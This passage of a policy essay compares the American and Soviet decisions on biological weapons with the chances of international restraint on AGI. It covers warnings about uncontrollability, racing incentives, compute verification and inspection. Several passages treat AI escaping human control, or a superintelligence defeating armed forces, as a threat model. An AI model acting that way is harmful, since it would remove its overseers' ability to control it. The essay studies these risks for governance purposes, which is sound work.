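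The warning may also make AGI more attractive, because a machine that nobody could stop would have to be extraordinarily capable. Nixon had the same difficulty when he publicly called the consequences of biological weapons "massive". Roussel and colleagues find that confidence that superintelligence is possible encourages racing. In their formulas, doubling the uncertainty about the technology lowers the thresholds for pausing from about 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. An expert who tells ministers that AGI is both imminent and uncontrollable may therefore raise their estimate of the danger while removing the doubts that would have made them willing to wait.

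Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute and one of Roussel's co-authors, announces an essay on his website, Keep the Future Human, arguing that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". If leaders believed this, they would see little value in such a system however capable it was, and their calculation would look more like the one for biological weapons. This is probably the most useful form of the warning for a government interested in power, but it is a strong claim about machines that nobody has built, and the people who sell AI systems will dispute it.

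A warning is easier to dismiss when the people who give it act against it. After Nixon's announcement, American intelligence sent false messages to Moscow. Whether or not those messages affected Moscow's decision, they gave Soviet officers who wanted to disbelieve Nixon something to cite. With AI, the contradiction is public. The companies that warn of losing control continue to train more capable systems, and American officials who discuss safety with China also say that nothing else would matter if China took the lead.

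The companies can answer that they cannot leave the race unilaterally, which is consistent with the trust dilemma. But a foreign government cannot easily distinguish a reluctant racer from an eager one, because both spend money on the same things. Katzke and Futerman conclude that public commitments are weak, because a state that cheats loses some credibility, but no realistic commitment could outweigh a threat to its survival. They rely instead on letting each side see what the other is doing.

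### Where AGI may be easier to restrain

The comparison with biological weapons is too pessimistic in some respects. An uncontrollable AI system would endanger its owner before anyone else. Katzke and Futerman point out that a superintelligence able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. Roussel and colleagues describe loss of control as a danger to developer and rival alike. Soviet leaders could see cheating as an advantage because a secret weapons plant mainly threatened foreigners, whereas a government that cheated on an AGI ban would bear the worst risk itself.

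This argument is not decisive, because leaders do not always act on dangers to their own people. The Soviet leaders continued their programme after the deaths at Sverdlovsk. Those deaths did not threaten the state, however, and a leader who believed that AGI might overthrow him would have a personal reason for caution that Brezhnev lacked. But he would have to believe it, and a scientist with a plan for controlling AGI would be there to reassure him.

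The American decision also survived Soviet cheating, because the Soviet program did not make disease any more useful to an American commander. A country can keep up restraint that serves its own interests even when a rival cheats. With AGI, this would depend on why the country had held back. If its leaders believed that nobody could ever control AGI, a foreign project would be terrible news but would give them no reason to build their own. If they believed only that the methods of control were not ready yet, the same news would probably end their restraint.

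Proposals for AI agreements assume the weaker belief. Finke thinks a country would most likely invoke a change of circumstances if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members had. Finke recommends letting countries withdraw at four months' notice, roughly the fastest anyone has built a leading data centre, so that members could stay ahead of an outsider. Members of such an agreement promise to wait only while others wait, a condition Nixon's decision did not have.

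The strongest practical reason for optimism is that computing sites may be easier to inspect than laboratories. A few flasks can hold the start of a biological weapon, while leading AI systems need enormous buildings full of specialised chips. Katzke and Futerman expect satellites to see these sites and think a superintelligence project would be extremely hard to hide. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) acknowledge that many of the best technical tools for verifying compliance do not exist yet, but argue that inspectors with physical access to data centres could often take their place.

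The nuclear record offers some support. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that the strongest widely used verification system for each of three types of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, although weaker earlier ones did fail. From this it draws "qualified optimism" about AI that needs a great deal of computing power. An independent contractor working with OpenAI, which has an interest in the subject, did the research, though readers can check the history. But governments built the stronger verification systems after weaker ones had failed, and they might not get a second attempt with AI that could escape control.

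It is also much easier to see a building than to know what the machines inside it are doing, and a data centre, like a Soviet reserve plant, could change its purpose when ordered. An inspector would need to examine the computing work itself, which contains companies' secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which proposes six layers of checks, notes that existing cryptographic proofs of such work do not hide a model's design. American officials rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001 partly to protect trade secrets, and those of AI companies would be worth much more.

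The advantage may not last, either. Katzke and Futerman concede that developers might learn to spread a training run over many smaller sites or to complete one with far less computing power. Finke notes that a cap on computing power would not stop progress even if everyone obeyed it, because data and methods would keep improving.

A right to inspect does little unless governments use it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that no party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever carried out one of the "challenge inspections" that the treaty allows on suspicion. Finke attributes governments' acceptance of nuclear inspectors to their strong belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. That fits the biological case, in which American officials thought too little of the weapon to insist on inspection. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only of countries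 without nuclear weapons, so the United States and the Soviet Union, whose leaders supposedly held this belief, did not have to accept them. An AI agreement would have to bind the leading powers themselves.

### What one pair of cases can support

The two decisions are a poor test of what happens when someone tells a government that a technology is uncontrollable, even though rival governments considered the same weapon at about the same time and chose differently. In Washington that claim was one of several reasons that all favoured renunciation, and there is no record that anyone in Moscow discussed it. Nobody can therefore measure the claim's effect by comparing the outcomes.

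The two governments also watched each other, and Soviet advocates of biological weapons used a supposed American programme to justify their own, so the two cases are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be.

This pair also leaves out weapons that governments treated in other ways. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* lists several that countries have mostly avoided without any formal agreement, including neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons that scatter debris. It also describes the rules on submarines, air-delivered weapons and poison gas from the turn of the twentieth century. Governments seem to have sincerely wanted these rules but could not keep them in wartime. None of these weapons could act against its owner on purpose, so adding them would improve the evidence about restraint in general more than the evidence about AGI.

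The first atomic bomb may be a closer parallel. Before the first test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, who later said it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to run that risk. His colleagues calculated that it would not happen, and the test went ahead after Germany had surrendered. The government had faced a claim that an enormously valuable weapon might destroy everyone, and it treated the claim as a question for its own scientists. They could answer it with physics they understood well, but no comparable calculation exists for a system that makes its own decisions.

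AGI also differs from every weapon on these lists because it does not exist yet. American officials in 1969 were judging a known weapon after 25 years of research and testing, and they still disagreed about whether anyone could control it. Ministers who hear that AGI is uncontrollable have to judge a forecast. The Politburo had to do the same when it read Ovchinnikov's memorandum, and in 1971 it accepted the optimistic forecast.

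Two cases are more useful for refuting general rules than for establishing them. The American decision shows that a great power may give up a type of weapon before its rival does, and the Soviet decision shows that the rival may not follow, even after signing a treaty. Neither decision shows how likely a government is to hold back from AGI, because the weapon's perceived worth seems to have mattered more to leaders in both countries than any warning, and leaders' estimates of what AGI is worth are still changing.
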